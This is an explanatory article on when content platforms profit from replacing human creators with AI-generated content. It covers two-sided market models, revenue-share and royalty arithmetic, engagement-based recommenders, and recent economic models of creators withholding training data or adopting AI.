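# When content platforms replace human contributors with generated content, and what the remaining system optimizes

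## How content platforms earn money and what creators supply

A content platform, such as YouTube, TikTok, Instagram or Spotify, is an online service that distributes text, images, music or video, most of it made by people outside the company. These people are called creators or contributors. The company earns money by selling advertising or subscriptions, and it gives creators a share of the money or of the audience's attention. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) reports that more than five billion people use social media, spending over two hours a day on it, and that they upload about 34 million videos a day to TikTok alone.

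Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video from a short instruction, gives these companies another source of content. Generated content is material made mainly by an AI model, regardless of who requested it. Substitution is a shift of the audience's attention from human-made content to generated content. Whether substitution helps the company depends on what human creators contribute to it and what they cost.

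### Why viewers and creators need each other

A free video site that sells advertising needs both viewers and creators. Viewers come for the videos, and creators upload because there are viewers, so a new site must attract both groups at about the same time. In *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2002), the economists Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole observed that companies usually solve this problem by attracting one group at a loss and making money from another. Console makers sold consoles cheaply and collected royalties from game developers. Free television charged advertisers instead of viewers.

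A two-sided platform is a business that serves two groups, here viewers and creators, each of which values the platform more when the other is well represented. In Armstrong's *Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, one group's benefit from joining depends on how many of the other group join. On a video site, quality matters too, since a thousand dull uploads may do less for viewers than one good one. The cross-side effect is therefore the change in one group's benefit when the other group changes in size or quality. Generated content can increase the number of videos and change their quality at the same time, and these two changes may affect viewers in opposite ways.

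*Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2005) defines a market as two-sided if the volume of business depends on how the platform splits its charges between the two groups, and not only on the total. Ordinary retail doesn't meet this definition, because whether the shop or the customer formally owes a sales tax, the price adjusts and the same sales go through. A video site does meet it. If the site cuts creators' pay by a dollar and gives viewers a dollar's worth of relief from advertising, the viewers have no practical way to hand the dollar back, because they never bargain with creators. Some creators then upload less, which changes both what the site offers and how much people watch.

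Advertisers make a third group, and Bhargava (2021), in *The Creator Economy*, built a model of all three that fits the video site closely. Let Q be the amount of content and A the amount of advertising. The number of views is

V = α(Q) − δA,

where α(Q) rises with content, but more slowly the more there already is, and δ measures how much viewers dislike ads. Advertisers' demand rises with Q and falls with the price p of showing an ad once: A = β(Q)e^(−bp), where b measures how sensitive advertisers are to the price. The platform hands a fraction γ of its advertising revenue to creators and makes a profit of

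Π = (1 − γ)pA − λδA − c(Q).

The second term is the cost of placing ads, which grows with viewers' distaste for them, and the third is the cost of running the service. Each creator earns money in proportion to what they contribute and decides how much to upload by weighing those earnings against the cost of production.

A larger γ attracts more content, and through it more viewers and advertisers, but leaves the platform a smaller share. Maximizing the profit over p gives p = 1/b + λδ/(1 − γ), so if λ, the unit cost of placing ads, is positive, the platform responds to a larger γ by raising its ad price and selling fewer ads. Creators then get a larger fraction of the revenue from fewer ads. Bhargava concludes that a moderate γ serves everyone better than an extreme one, and that the interests of platforms and creators in setting it conflict only partly. However, the model covers creators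 who work for advertising money, and a great many people who post online never receive any.

### What creators get in return

The most direct reward is a revenue share, the fraction of the money earned on a piece of content that goes to its creator. YouTube pays creators 55% of net advertising revenue on ordinary videos and 45% of an allocated pool on short ones. If the example video site follows the 55% rule and earns $10 per thousand views (an invented figure), the creator gets $5.50 and the site keeps $4.50. The site pays nothing for a video that nobody watches, so creators bear the cost of their own failures, and human supply is cheaper for the platform than it looks from the percentage alone.

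Music services mostly use a royalty pool, which divides a fixed share of the service's revenue among rights holders according to plays. Spotify puts roughly two-thirds of its music revenue into royalties, and a rights holder whose artist accounts for 1% of a country's streams receives 1% of the recording royalties there. The rights holder, typically a label or distributor, then pays the artist. A newcomer lowers everyone else's earnings from the pool even by attracting listeners at hours when nobody was listening before, because the extra plays bring in little or no extra subscription money and the same sum is divided among more plays. Under a revenue share, by contrast, a newcomer lowers an established creator's earnings only by taking viewers away.

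The remaining reward is exposure, or traffic when the audience moves on to the creator's own site. *Generative AI, online platforms and compensation for content* (Paris and Benghozi, 2025) uses Google and news publishers as its case. Google sends a publisher a visitor when a reader follows a link from the search page, but if the summary on that page satisfies the reader, Google has used the article without sending anyone. No contract sets how much traffic Google must provide in return for using articles, and publishers have little leverage. Paris and Benghozi note a similar imbalance in music, where removing a song from Spotify may hurt the artist badly while Spotify loses perhaps a few subscribers.

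In *Paying Attention*, Srinivasan (2023) studied how attention affects the amount people post on Reddit, a network of discussion forums where most posters are anonymous and earn nothing. Across some two billion posts, people whose post reached the top fifth by upvotes (Reddit's equivalent of likes) produced 183% more posts a day over the following month than people whose post did not. On TikTok the figure was 190%, though the hope of money may explain part of it there. He then ran an experiment covering ninety thousand posters, using bots to add comments to randomly chosen posts. Three extra comments raised the poster's output by 15%. Six had no effect on average, partly because Reddit's users responded worse to those comments and more often accused the commenters of being bots.

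They were right, since a language model had written all of the comments. Posters worked harder in response to generated comments if the comments were good enough, which suggests that a platform could imitate its audience as well as its creators.

The first 20 upvotes increased a poster's output far more than the next 200. Platforms can therefore keep many small contributors posting by giving them very little attention, and Srinivasan's model implies that a platform may profit from showing some poor content to keep its creators contributing. Srinivasan also cites a 2011 study by Zhang and Zhu, which found that when people in mainland China lost access to Wikipedia, contributors elsewhere, who had lost only part of their audience, wrote less. When a platform shifts views to generated content, human creators likewise lose some of their audience.

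Chen and colleagues treat the choice between rewarding creators with money and with exposure as one problem. A platform can use each minute of a viewer's attention to show an ad, which earns money now, or a creator's video, which encourages the creator to make better content that will attract more attention later. In their model, the most profitable feed includes some videos that aren't worth the particular viewer's time, because the exposure motivates the creator and other viewers benefit. If the platform can also pay creators money, then under a mild technical condition, those below a certain ability get only exposure, while those above it get a fixed amount of exposure plus money. The more a platform earns per ad, the more it prefers to pay money, because giving creators exposure means forgoing more ad revenue. The model has not been tested on data, though it fits the mix of reach and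 payment programs on TikTok and YouTube.

### What the recommender maximizes

Nobody can look through 34 million new videos a day, so platforms use a recommender, a system that chooses which item each user sees next. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe its core as a scoring function s(u, i, c), which estimates how useful it would be to show item i to user u in context c (such as the time of day or the device). Engineers train the function on logs of many users' past behavior. The system then scores many candidates and shows the highest-scoring ones in order. In the standard design, one neural network represents the user as a list of numbers, another does the same for the item, and the similarity of the two lists gives a quick score for drawing up a shortlist. A slower, more precise model then ranks the shortlist.

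Training of this kind needs recorded outcomes to check its predictions against. The logs record viewers' clicks, watch time, likes, shares and purchases, which are collectively called engagement, but not whether viewers were glad they spent the evening watching.

The social network X is unusual in having published ranking code. Its documentation defines a post's final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement. The marketing news site PPC Land counted fifteen predicted actions in one release, including likes, replies and reposts, which raise the score, and blocks, mutes and reports, which lower it. A model can learn the probability of each action from data, but the company chooses the weights. Doubling the weight on replies would favor posts that start arguments, even if users' tastes stayed the same.

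A predicted engagement score is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system maximizes in place of what its owner or users want. It overlaps with the long-term profit the owner wants and the worthwhile content the user wants, but it isn't the same as either. Engineers know this, and De Pasquale and colleagues mention research on optimizing for satisfaction or for retention (whether people keep coming back), but sparse data and slow feedback make this difficult. If a user quits in March because of what the feed showed her over the winter, the platform gets one data point and can't tell from it which video was responsible.

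Creators also respond to the score. De Pasquale and colleagues describe them shifting toward formats and topics known to draw engagement, such as sensational or easily shared ones. But a person who makes videos also has a subject they care about, a reputation and limited time, all of which slow the shift.

### Who keeps the saving

The video site can allow people to upload generated content, give them tools to make it, or produce it itself. Suppose a human creator spends $4 to make a video that will draw a thousand views, and an AI model can make one for $0.50. These figures are also invented, and the comparison assumes for now that viewers watch both videos for the same length of time.

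A tolerant site hosts whatever people upload, generated or not. Spotify's stated policy, for example, leaves the use of AI to artists and aims its filters at spam and impersonation. The uploader spends $0.50 where a human creator spent $4 and still collects $5.50, so the uploader keeps the whole saving and the site still gets its $4.50. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models uploads in the same way. AI lowers the creator's cost, while the platform keeps a fixed commission, estimated in the paper at 30% to 45% in practice. A tolerant platform gains only if the cheaper uploads increase total viewing, or if it later cuts the revenue share because creators can now live on less. It may also lose, since viewers in the paper's model place less value on content labeled as AI.

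When the site gives creators generation tools, it takes over the cost of running the model. The creator's $4 falls to almost nothing, the site's $4.50 falls to $4, and the site has to recover the difference by getting more or better videos or by charging for the tool. Bhargava studied creator toolkits before generative AI was widespread and found that they benefit the platform most when they are easy for everyone to learn, because creators then become more alike and compete harder. Tools that take a long time to master widen the gap between creators and concentrate supply among a few of them. A tool that needs only a typed request seems easy to learn, though skill in using it may vary more than that suggests.

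First-party content is content that the platform makes or owns itself, and in Bhargava's model the platform does not share revenue from it. If the site generates the video, it earns $10, spends $0.50 and keeps $9.50, which includes both the saving on production and the margin the creator used to earn. A platform may still choose, or be required, to share some of this money with creators. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models a marketplace that offers its own AI-generated works beside those of its creators. Under one of the rules the paper compares, the marketplace shares part of its AI revenue with the creators whose work trained the model, at the same rate it pays them on their own sales.

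A site that replaced all its human contributors with generated content would no longer be two-sided in the sense above. It would resemble a broadcaster that makes its own programs, where only viewers and advertisers have choices to make, as Chen and colleagues note of the older economics of media. The site would have no contributors to pay, and none who could take their work elsewhere.

The gap between $9.50 and $4.50 makes substitution attractive, but it depends on assumptions that may fail: that viewers watch generated videos for as long, that advertisers pay as much to appear beside them, and that the remaining human creators carry on as before. One question is therefore when substitution is profitable for the platform. Another is what the system optimizes once people with aims of their own no longer make the content. A recommender can only choose among the things human creators decide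 to make, but a platform that also owns the generator can use the same engagement score to determine what gets made.

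## When generated content is cheaper for a platform than paying creators

In the invented example above, the video site kept $5 more from a video it generated than from one a creator uploaded. How much of that $5 the site could keep depends on why it pays creators. Economists had explained such payments long before software could generate videos, and they had also studied platforms that compete with their own suppliers, as console makers and online shops do.

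### Why a platform pays one side and charges the other

In the basic model of Rochet and Tirole, a platform charges two groups a fee each time a member of one deals with a member of the other, as when a gamer buys a developer's game. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two fees, k the platform's cost per transaction, and D₁ and D₂ the fraction of each group willing to take part at its fee. Profit is

π = (p₁ + p₂ − k) · D₁(p₁) · D₂(p₂).

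The fractions multiply because a transaction needs both parties. An extra cent on either fee widens the margin by the same cent, so at the most profitable fees it must drive away the same percentage of gamers as of developers. If it drove away more gamers, the platform could move a cent of the charge over to developers and do more business at the same margin. In terms of elasticities (η, the percentage of a group that leaves when its fee rises by 1%), the condition is

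p₁ + p₂ − k = p₁/η₁ = p₂/η₂.

Each fee is therefore proportional to its group's elasticity. By contrast, an ordinary monopolist with two separate products charges more where customers are less sensitive to price, as Schmalensee (2014) points out in *An Instant Classic*.

The most profitable fees for the two groups can be very different. Suppose gamers value a transaction at anywhere from nothing to $10, developers at anywhere from nothing to $20, both evenly spread, and each transaction costs the platform $3. The platform then earns the most by charging gamers $1 and developers $11. Charging both groups $6 would bring in the same $12 per transaction but reduce the number of transactions, and therefore profit, by about 31%.

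Fees in this model are always positive. Armstrong's model fits creators better, because in it a platform may pay people to join. The platform charges for being on board, like a bar with a cover charge. Suppose a site has n viewers, each of whom values one more creator at a, and that serving a creator costs the site f. When a creator joins, the site can raise what it takes from every viewer by a (on a free site, by showing more ads) without leaving any viewer worse off, and so it gains an. The most profitable charge for a creator is

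p = f − an + m,

where m is the usual monopoly markup, which is larger when creators respond less to price. The middle term is the "discount" that Peitz (2025), in *Asymmetric Platform Oligopoly*, describes as a way of attracting users. With a million viewers who each value another creator at a tenth of a cent, the discount is $1,000. If f is $100 and m is $400, p is −$500, and the site pays each creator $500 to be there.

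Generated content can lower a, because one more human creator adds less to a feed that already holds plenty of generated videos viewers like. If a fell to 0.03 cents and the markup stayed the same, the discount would shrink to $300 and the site would do best by charging creators $200. But a could also rise if viewers tired of generated clips and valued each remaining human creator more. So the theory gives reason to expect creators' pay to depend on what viewers think of generated content, but no general reason to expect it to fall.

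### When a platform makes its own content

Hagiu and Spulber (2013), in *First-Party Content and Coordination in Two-Sided Markets*, studied how much a platform should invest in its own content. The answer depends on whether expectations are favorable, meaning that viewers and creators each assume the other group will join. If expectations are unfavorable, the platform has to set its prices and investment to rule out the outcome in which nobody joins because nobody thinks anyone else will.

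A platform's own content can break that deadlock if viewers would come for it even without creators. Content that substitutes for outsiders' work does this well, since viewers want it most when outsiders are missing. The standard example is Microsoft's game Halo, which competed with other publishers' games on the Xbox. Content that complements outsiders' work is poorly suited to this. Xbox Live, Microsoft's online gaming service, was of little use to anyone who expected to have no games to play on it. Platforms that people doubt will succeed therefore typically invest more in substitutes, and less in complements, than platforms that everyone expects to succeed.

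A new video app with no creators has a reason to generate its own videos that YouTube does not have, because people already expect YouTube to have videos. An established platform's reason must instead be to save money or to compete with rivals. Hagiu and Spulber find that an incumbent facing an entrant invests at least as much in first-party content as it would if it were alone in the market.

An established platform also knows what sells. *Firm Strategies in the “Mid Tail” of Platform-Based Retailing* (Jiang, Jerath and Srinivasan, 2011) notes that Amazon tends to sell high-demand products itself and leave slow-selling ones to independent sellers, who pay it a fee on each sale. For products in between, Amazon can watch the independents' early sales and take over the products that sell well. A seller who foresees this has a reason to hide high demand by giving poorer service and selling less.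 Amazon then earns less in fees and learns less about the product, and in the model it may do better by giving up the option to sell the product itself.

Creators on a video site are in a weaker position than Amazon's sellers because the site counts the views, so they can't hide a hit from it. They can still hold back a new format or publish it somewhere else first. The sorting by demand carries over more directly. A generated clip costs the same whether ten people watch it or ten million, while a creator's payment grows with the audience, so the site saves most by generating what many people will watch.

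### A break-even rule

A simple rule, offered here as an illustration and not as a published result, puts numbers on this. Let r be the revenue from one view of a human-made clip and s the creator's share of it, so that the site keeps r(1 − s). Let d be the fraction of revenue that the site loses because viewers like generated content less and watch less of it, and let c be the cost of one generated clip and N its number of views. A view of the generated clip then leaves the site with r(1 − d) − c/N. Generation beats paying a creator when

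r(1 − d) − c/N > r(1 − s), which rearranges to N > c / (r(s − d)).

If r = $0.002 ($2 per thousand views), s = 0.45 (YouTube's rate on short videos), d = 0.10 and c = $1, the site saves $0.0007 per view, so the clip needs about 1,430 views to pay for itself. If d is as large as s, the site saves nothing and the clip never pays for itself. Viewing records from video platforms give some measure of d.

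The earlier example was much more generous to generation. There the site would come out ahead unless viewers' dislike cut its revenue by half.

The cost c has to cover every attempt, including the ones the site throws away. If the site publishes one generated clip in four, c is four times the price of a single attempt, plus the cost of checking all four. The table gives the views needed at several assumed values of c, with r fixed at $0.002 and s at 0.45.

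| Full cost of one published clip | Views needed if d = 0 | Views needed if d = 0.10 | Views needed if d = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 11,100 | 14,300 | 33,300 |
| $1 | 1,110 | 1,430 | 3,330 |
| $0.10 | 111 | 143 | 333 |
| $0.01 | 12 | 15 | 34 |

A tenfold fall in cost lowers the threshold tenfold, while a fall in d from 0.30 to 0.10 lowers it only by a factor of 2.3. Over this range, cheaper generation therefore lowers the threshold more than better generation does. This no longer holds when d is close to s, because a small improvement in quality can then decide whether generation ever pays.

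Creators are hardest to undercut on obscure subjects that few people watch. The site pays nine cents for a human-made clip with 100 views, far less than the $1 it spends to generate a clip. Because the site also pays for generated clips that few people watch, any savings depend on the average views across everything it generates. A hundred clips at $1 each need about 143,000 views in total to break even, and a single hit could supply them all.

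A clip made for one viewer (N = 1) must cost less than $0.0007, about 1,400 times less than the $1 clip. Generating a personal video for every user is much harder to justify on cost than generating one video for everyone, unless the personal version earns much more per view.

For people who post without pay, s = 0. The platform has no payment to save, so a generated clip has to earn more per view than the human one it replaces. A clip that costs $1 to generate and earns 5% more per view needs 10,000 views to break even. A platform whose contributors receive only attention has little to gain by replacing them on cost grounds, though it might still do so to get more engaging videos.

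The rule also holds only if each generated view replaces a human-made one. If people would otherwise have spent that time away from the site, the platform would have earned nothing from it, so the $1 clip needs only about 560 views to break even.

### When creators leave

So far the remaining creators have carried on as before. Suppose instead that whenever the site moves 1% of its original views to generated clips, it loses e% of the remaining human-made views, because some creators leave and their audiences go with them. With c/N small enough to ignore, the site gains r(s − d) on each view it moves and forfeits its own cut, r(1 − s), on each view it loses. For a site that starts with only human work, the first move pays only when

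e < (s − d) / (1 − s),

which is about 0.64 with the numbers above. A site that loses half a percent of its human-made views for every percent it moves comes out ahead, and one that loses eight tenths of a percent does not. Natural experiments on art and image platforms bear on how large e might be.

Later moves cost the site less than the first, since e% of a smaller quantity is a smaller loss. With e = 1, the site's profit per thousand original views starts at $1.10, falls to about $1.06 when it has moved a fifth of them, and then climbs to $1.25 when no human work is left. By then the site has lost 31% of its viewing but earns 13% more. With e = 2, complete replacement leaves it with $0.99, less than it started with. A platform that tried substitution on a small scale, saw profit fall and stopped might therefore wrongly conclude that complete replacement would also lower profit.

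This result depends heavily on d staying at 0.10 after all human work is gone from the site. That is doubtful if the generator needs new human work to learn from, as it does in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*. Creators also differ in how many people they attract. Rochet and Tirole call a user "marquee" if their presence makes a platform more attractive to the other side, and in their model such users get better terms. If the first creators to leave are the ones people came for, e is high at the start, when it does the most damage.

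In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Content Creation, and Platforms*, Katsamakas and Sanchez-Cartas reach the more reassuring conclusion that the search engine they model never finds it optimal to cut creators out completely. The search engine summarizes other people's pages and chooses how good to make the summaries. Better summaries keep more readers and revenue on the search page. Creators enter the market only if they expect to cover their costs, so their number falls in proportion to the revenue the summaries take.

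The reason is that the platform also sells access to developers. Their output rises with the number of creators but at a diminishing rate, so the last few creators are very valuable to the platform. Without the developers, the platform's profit in the model would keep rising as its summaries improved. The result gives little reassurance about a video site with no comparable use for varied human work.

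### Advertisers, lawsuits and rivals

Advertisers may dislike generated content more than viewers do. The rule can account for this with a higher d. If viewers' dislike costs the site 10% of its revenue and advertisers also pay 20% less for each ad beside a generated clip, the combined d is 0.28, and the $1 clip needs about 2,900 views. If advertisers pay 40% less, d is 0.46, just above the creator's share, and the site would earn more by paying creators even if generation were free.

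Legal liability is harder to include because claims are rare but large. The rules that shield a host from claims over what its users post may not cover clips the host makes itself. Suppose one generated clip in 10,000 leads to a claim that costs $50,000. That adds an average of $5 to the cost of each clip and raises the threshold from 1,430 views to about 8,600. Cutting the price of generation from $1 to a cent would then lower the threshold only to about 7,200. For a platform that worries about lawsuits, the falling cost of AI video may matter less than how often the videos defame someone or copy a protected character.

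Competition between platforms changes the calculation more than either of these, since a platform's rivals can make the same saving. *Hybrid Platform Competition* (Li, Li and Luo, 2026) models two platforms that host outside sellers and can also offer their own products. Each buyer joins one platform, while sellers join any platform where they can make a profit. The platforms first choose how many product categories to enter, then set the fee that buyers pay. Each extra buyer attracts more sellers, who pay commission, so a buyer is worth more to the platform than the fee alone. Both platforms therefore add products mainly to win buyers.

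When two competing platforms add their own products, and those products don't compete with what sellers offer, each platform ends up with the same fees, the same number of sellers and the same half of the buyers as if neither had added anything. Both are worse off by what the products cost. Neither can stop alone, because it would lose buyers to the other. If the products also earn money directly, both platforms end up even worse off, because each buyer becomes more valuable and they compete harder for buyers.

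If that carries over to video, viewers would get much of what platforms save on creators' pay, through fewer ads or more content. The comparison is imperfect, because people switch between video apps several times an evening and most are free to join. But it suggests that the $5 in the invented example is the most a platform could gain, and that it would gain the full amount only if its rivals couldn't make the same savings.

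In the model, when a platform's own products drive sellers out, an extra buyer attracts fewer sellers than before, so platforms compete less for buyers and their profits recover somewhat. By the same logic, two video sites that both displace their creators would have less reason to compete for viewers. A ban on first-party products still benefits both platforms and sellers in the model. Buyers are worse off under a ban if they value those products highly enough, even when the products have pushed sellers out.

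## Economic models in which creators can leave or withhold their work

The calculation above assumed that creators leave at a fixed rate, e. In practice, creators decide whether a platform is still worth their time, and the platform can influence that decision. Since 2024, economists and computer scientists have published models in which creators can leave, refuse to let the platform's AI learn from their work, or start using AI themselves. These results come from proofs and simulations, so they are only as reliable as the models' assumptions.

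### A shop that sells its creators' pictures and its own

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, by Luo, Manzoor, Yang and Yao, models an image marketplace like Shutterstock or Adobe Stock, where a buyer can purchase a creator's picture or type a request into the marketplace's own generator. There are two creators, one weaker and one stronger, at opposite ends of a line of length 1, and buyers' tastes are spread evenly along it. A buyer's net value from a creator's picture is its quality minus its price and minus the buyer's distance from the creator, which measures how far the picture is from what the buyer wanted.

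A generated picture matches the buyer's taste exactly, but the generator has to learn from the creators' work. If the shop trains it on both creators' work, the generator's quality is a base level plus the average of the creators' qualities. If the shop has only one creator's work, quality falls, and buyers whose tastes are far from hers must put more effort into prompting. With neither creator's work, the generator is assumed to earn nothing.

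Each creator receives a fixed share of the sales of her own pictures and pays a cost to take part. If she leaves, she takes her training data with her. The shop first sets one price for both creators' pictures and another for generated ones. The creators then decide whether to stay, and then buyers choose.

Suppose two creators have qualities of 0.4 and 0.6, and the base quality is 0. Creators receive half of their sales revenue, and taking part costs them 0.0375 times their quality, or 0.015 for the weaker creator. Without a generator, the shop charges 0.25, and half of the buyers find nothing they want at that price. With one, it can charge 0.50 for a generated picture, which is its value to every buyer.

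If the shop pays nothing for training data, it keeps the full 0.50 from a generated picture but only half the price of a creator's. It would gain by pricing the creators' pictures too high for anyone to buy, except that the weaker creator would then leave. At a price P, she sells to buyers within a distance of 0.4 − P and earns half of P(0.4 − P). She covers her cost only if P(0.4 − P) is at least 0.03. The highest price that satisfies this is 0.30, so the shop charges 0.30 for the creators' pictures. A tenth of the buyers then buy from the weaker creator, three tenths buy from the stronger, and the remaining six tenths buy generated pictures.

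Losing the weaker creator would cost the shop far more than the revenue from her few sales. If the generator had only the stronger creator's work to learn from, the effort of prompting it would reduce each buyer's benefit by as much as settling for her picture would. Every buyer would then choose between the two on price and quality alone. If buyers chose the generator, the stronger creator would sell nothing and leave too, and the generator would have nothing left to learn from. If they chose her pictures, the generator would sell nothing. Either way, the shop would earn at most 0.045 per buyer, an eighth of the 0.36 it earns by keeping both creators.

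Even the buyers nearest to the weaker creator would value a generated picture more than hers, but they buy hers because the shop keeps its price low. Her sales are in effect the payment for her data. This pricing also protects her from better AI. When the base quality rises, the shop charges more for generated pictures but leaves the creators' price at 0.30, because her cost of staying has not changed.

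### What changes when the shop pays for training data

Suppose now that the shop must pay half its revenue from generated pictures to the creators who let it train on their work, split equally, and that either creator may opt out. The rule resembles Shutterstock's Contributor Fund. Luo and colleagues cite a March 2026 European Parliament resolution among the calls for this kind of compensation.

The weaker creator's data now earns her 0.119, about eight times her cost of taking part, whether or not she sells anything, so the shop no longer has to keep her pictures cheap. The shop keeps half of every sale, generated or not, so it seeks the highest total revenue. Nearly everyone will pay 0.50 for a generated picture. Only the buyers closest to the stronger creator will pay more than that for hers, and the best price to charge them is 0.55. At that price, nobody buys the weaker creator's pictures,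 the stronger creator sells to a twentieth of the buyers, and the generator sells to the rest, although generated pictures are no better and no cheaper than before.

| | No generator | Generator, data unpaid | Generator, data paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' pictures | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Buyers of the weaker creator | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Buyers of the stronger creator | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
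| Buyers of generated pictures | – | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Shop's profit | 0.063 | 0.360 | 0.251 |
| Weaker creator's profit | 0.004 | 0 | 0.104 |
| Stronger creator's profit | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.110 |
| Buyers' gain over the price paid | 0.073 | 0.050 | 0.001 |
| Total | 0.160 | 0.433 | 0.466 |

Both creators gain from the payment, and the weaker one gains most just as she loses her last buyer. The payment displaces her but keeps her from exiting. The shop loses 30% of its profit. Buyers lose almost all the value they had been getting above the price, because the shop can now charge nearly all of them what a picture is worth to them. The total rises because more buyers get a picture that fits their taste.

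With these numbers the shop would never pay for data voluntarily. It might if creators received a smaller share and faced a high cost of taking part, because keeping the weaker creator through sales alone would then require a very low price. In the paper's own example, with qualities of 0.7 and 0.4 and a creator share of 30%, the shop pays for data once the cost of taking part is high enough.

The displacement persists, within limits, when Luo and colleagues relax their assumptions. If the shop divided the payment according to each creator's contribution to quality, 0.024 would move from the weaker creator to the stronger, but the weaker creator would still sell nothing and stay. If even the fully trained generator needed a lot of prompting, the weaker creator would regain some buyers, but in the example this happens only once the effort lowers a buyer's payoff by more than about 0.24, nearly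 half the value of a generated picture.

Creators in this model don't choose the quantity or quality of their work, so the model leaves open whether someone who lives on data payments and has no audience would keep producing new pictures.

### Creators who can refuse to share

*Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) models creators who can stay on a platform while keeping their work out of its AI, as YouTube allows, whereas an unpaid creator in the shop could only stay or leave. This platform earns its revenue from traffic, so it is more like a feed than a shop. Creator i chooses the quality of her work, xᵢ, and how much of it to share with the AI. The AI's quality is α times the total work that creators share, and viewers divide their attention in proportion to quality. The platform promises a fraction ρ of the AI's revenue to creators who share, in proportion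 to how much each shared.

By sharing, a creator improves a competitor that will take some of her own audience. Most of the audience it takes belongs to other people, however, unless she is a star. The rule that follows is to share everything if

ρ > xᵢ / (X + αS),

and nothing if ρ is smaller, where X is all the human work on the platform and S is what the others have shared. When nobody else shares, someone who makes 30% of the human work holds out for more than 30% of the AI's revenue. Someone who makes 1% will share for anything above 1%.

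Each creator who shares increases S, which makes it harder for the others to refuse. If everyone else shares and α is 0.5, the star's threshold falls from 30% to 22%. Keinan and Ben-Porat compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by giving in, but all end up worse off than if none had. If the platform offers 20 equal creators 10% of the AI's revenue, each earns more by sharing, whatever the others do. But if all share and keep producing as much as before, each gets 30% less revenue than if all had refused.

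A right to opt out therefore helps stars a good deal but ordinary creators very little. On a large enough platform, almost any payment persuades everyone to share their data. The platform may still profit most by paying more than that, since better-paid creators make more content and so attract more traffic. In the simulations, platforms with strong AI did best by paying more than they needed to get everyone's data, but creators still produced less in total than they did alongside weak AI.

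Much of this depends on assuming that only human-made work draws people to the platform. Keinan and Ben-Porat justify the assumption by pointing to viewers' taste for originality. If generated clips also brought viewers in, the platform would have less reason to pay creators to produce more.

### Creators who use AI themselves

A creator who fears being displaced by AI can also adopt it. In *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) model a similar contest for attention, without payments for data. They first treat the AI as a single outside rival that learns from everything humans produce, and prove that human output stays at or above a certain fraction of a ceiling that doesn't depend on the AI. That fraction does depend on how well the AI uses its data (α), though they find the result encouraging. With the cost and traffic settings of their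 simulations, the guaranteed minimum is 37% of the ceiling when α is 1 and 11% when α is 10. In the simulations, human output and income both fall as the AI improves.

When every creator in the model can use the AI at no cost, those who find it most expensive to make things themselves switch to it. If the number of creators grows much faster than the audience, almost all of them do. The few efficient creators who still make their own work face less competition, and on average they produce and earn more than before.

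When creators work on several topics, there may be no stable outcome. In the paper's example, one of two creators switches to AI, and the other, facing stiffer competition, puts in less effort. The AI then has less to learn from and gets worse, so the first creator goes back to making things by hand. The second creator then switches to AI, and the cycle starts again.

A platform can lose revenue when its creators use AI, according to a model by Wu and colleagues in which the creators keep the savings. Suppose human work has a quality of 1 and costs 0.5 to make, AI work has a quality of 0.8 and costs 0.1, and the platform keeps 30% of revenue. Suppose also that viewers discount work labeled as AI almost completely in some subjects and hardly at all in others, and that the platform's detector is right 60% of the time. By the paper's formulas, 77% of creators then use AI, and the platform's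 revenue per creator falls from 0.30 to 0.21.

If creators must label AI work themselves, and the penalty is heavy enough to deter cheating, the share using AI falls to 46% and the platform's revenue rises back to 0.25. Creators' total profit falls from 0.30 to 0.26 per creator, which is still above the 0.20 they earned before AI. The platform benefits from such a rule only if the AI's quality and its cost savings are both moderate. When the AI is poor, the rule mostly discourages creators from using it and doesn't improve engagement enough to compensate. When the AI is very good, the labels lead viewers to undervalue good work, and human creation disappears with or without them. In this example, every creator uses AI once its quality is about 7% above human quality.

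### A bonus that needs no AI detector

*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models a platform that can't tell generated work from human work. For example, viewers might want pictures of a dog playing with a ball, in many breeds and settings. A creator who works by hand makes the version she likes, at a cost. The AI is free but produces a random version, and some versions come up far more often than people want them. The platform takes a share of the revenue from viewers' likes and earns the most when the mix of posts matches the mix of tastes.

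In the simplest example, half of the viewers want one kind of picture and half want another, but only 10% of the AI's pictures are the second kind. Without intervention, 95% of posts are generated. Because the second kind is scarce, each post of that kind earns more than usual. The platform can therefore pay a fixed bonus for any post whose ordinary earnings pass a threshold, without knowing who or what made it. Generated posts sometimes qualify, but about 70% of the bonuses go to human-made posts. The most profitable bonus reduces generated posts to 80% of the total and raises the platform's profit by about 2%.

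If the AI devotes 15% of its output to the second kind, every creator uses it unless the platform pays a bonus, and the bonus is still worth paying. At 20%, the platform does best to pay no bonus and let every creator use AI. That AI still serves half of the audience very poorly, but the platform earns only 5% less than it would with a perfect match.

How much the bonus helps also depends on the platform's unusually high share of revenue in these examples, which is 85%. YouTube keeps 55% on short videos. If the platform's share is 55% and the cost of handmade work again equals what a creator earns on a well-matched platform, the same formulas give no profitable bonus in either of the cases where one helped. The platform would pay the whole bonus but keep little more than half of the extra revenue.

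AI also cannot help the platform in this model. Every creator already posts before AI arrives, and a perfect match is already possible, so generated posts can only make things worse. Generated posts could help a platform that is short of videos.

### Does a platform need the people it replaces?

Several of these models share an argument against full replacement. AI learns from human work, so a platform that drives out its creators also cuts off its supply of training data. Ai, Simchi-Levi and Xu (2026) prove a version of this in *GenAI vs. Human Creators*. In their model, a platform must supply a set amount of content in every subject, from music to sport, at the lowest cost. Human work in one subject also helps the AI generate content in others. As long as human work in every subject helps in this way, the platform buys some of it in each.

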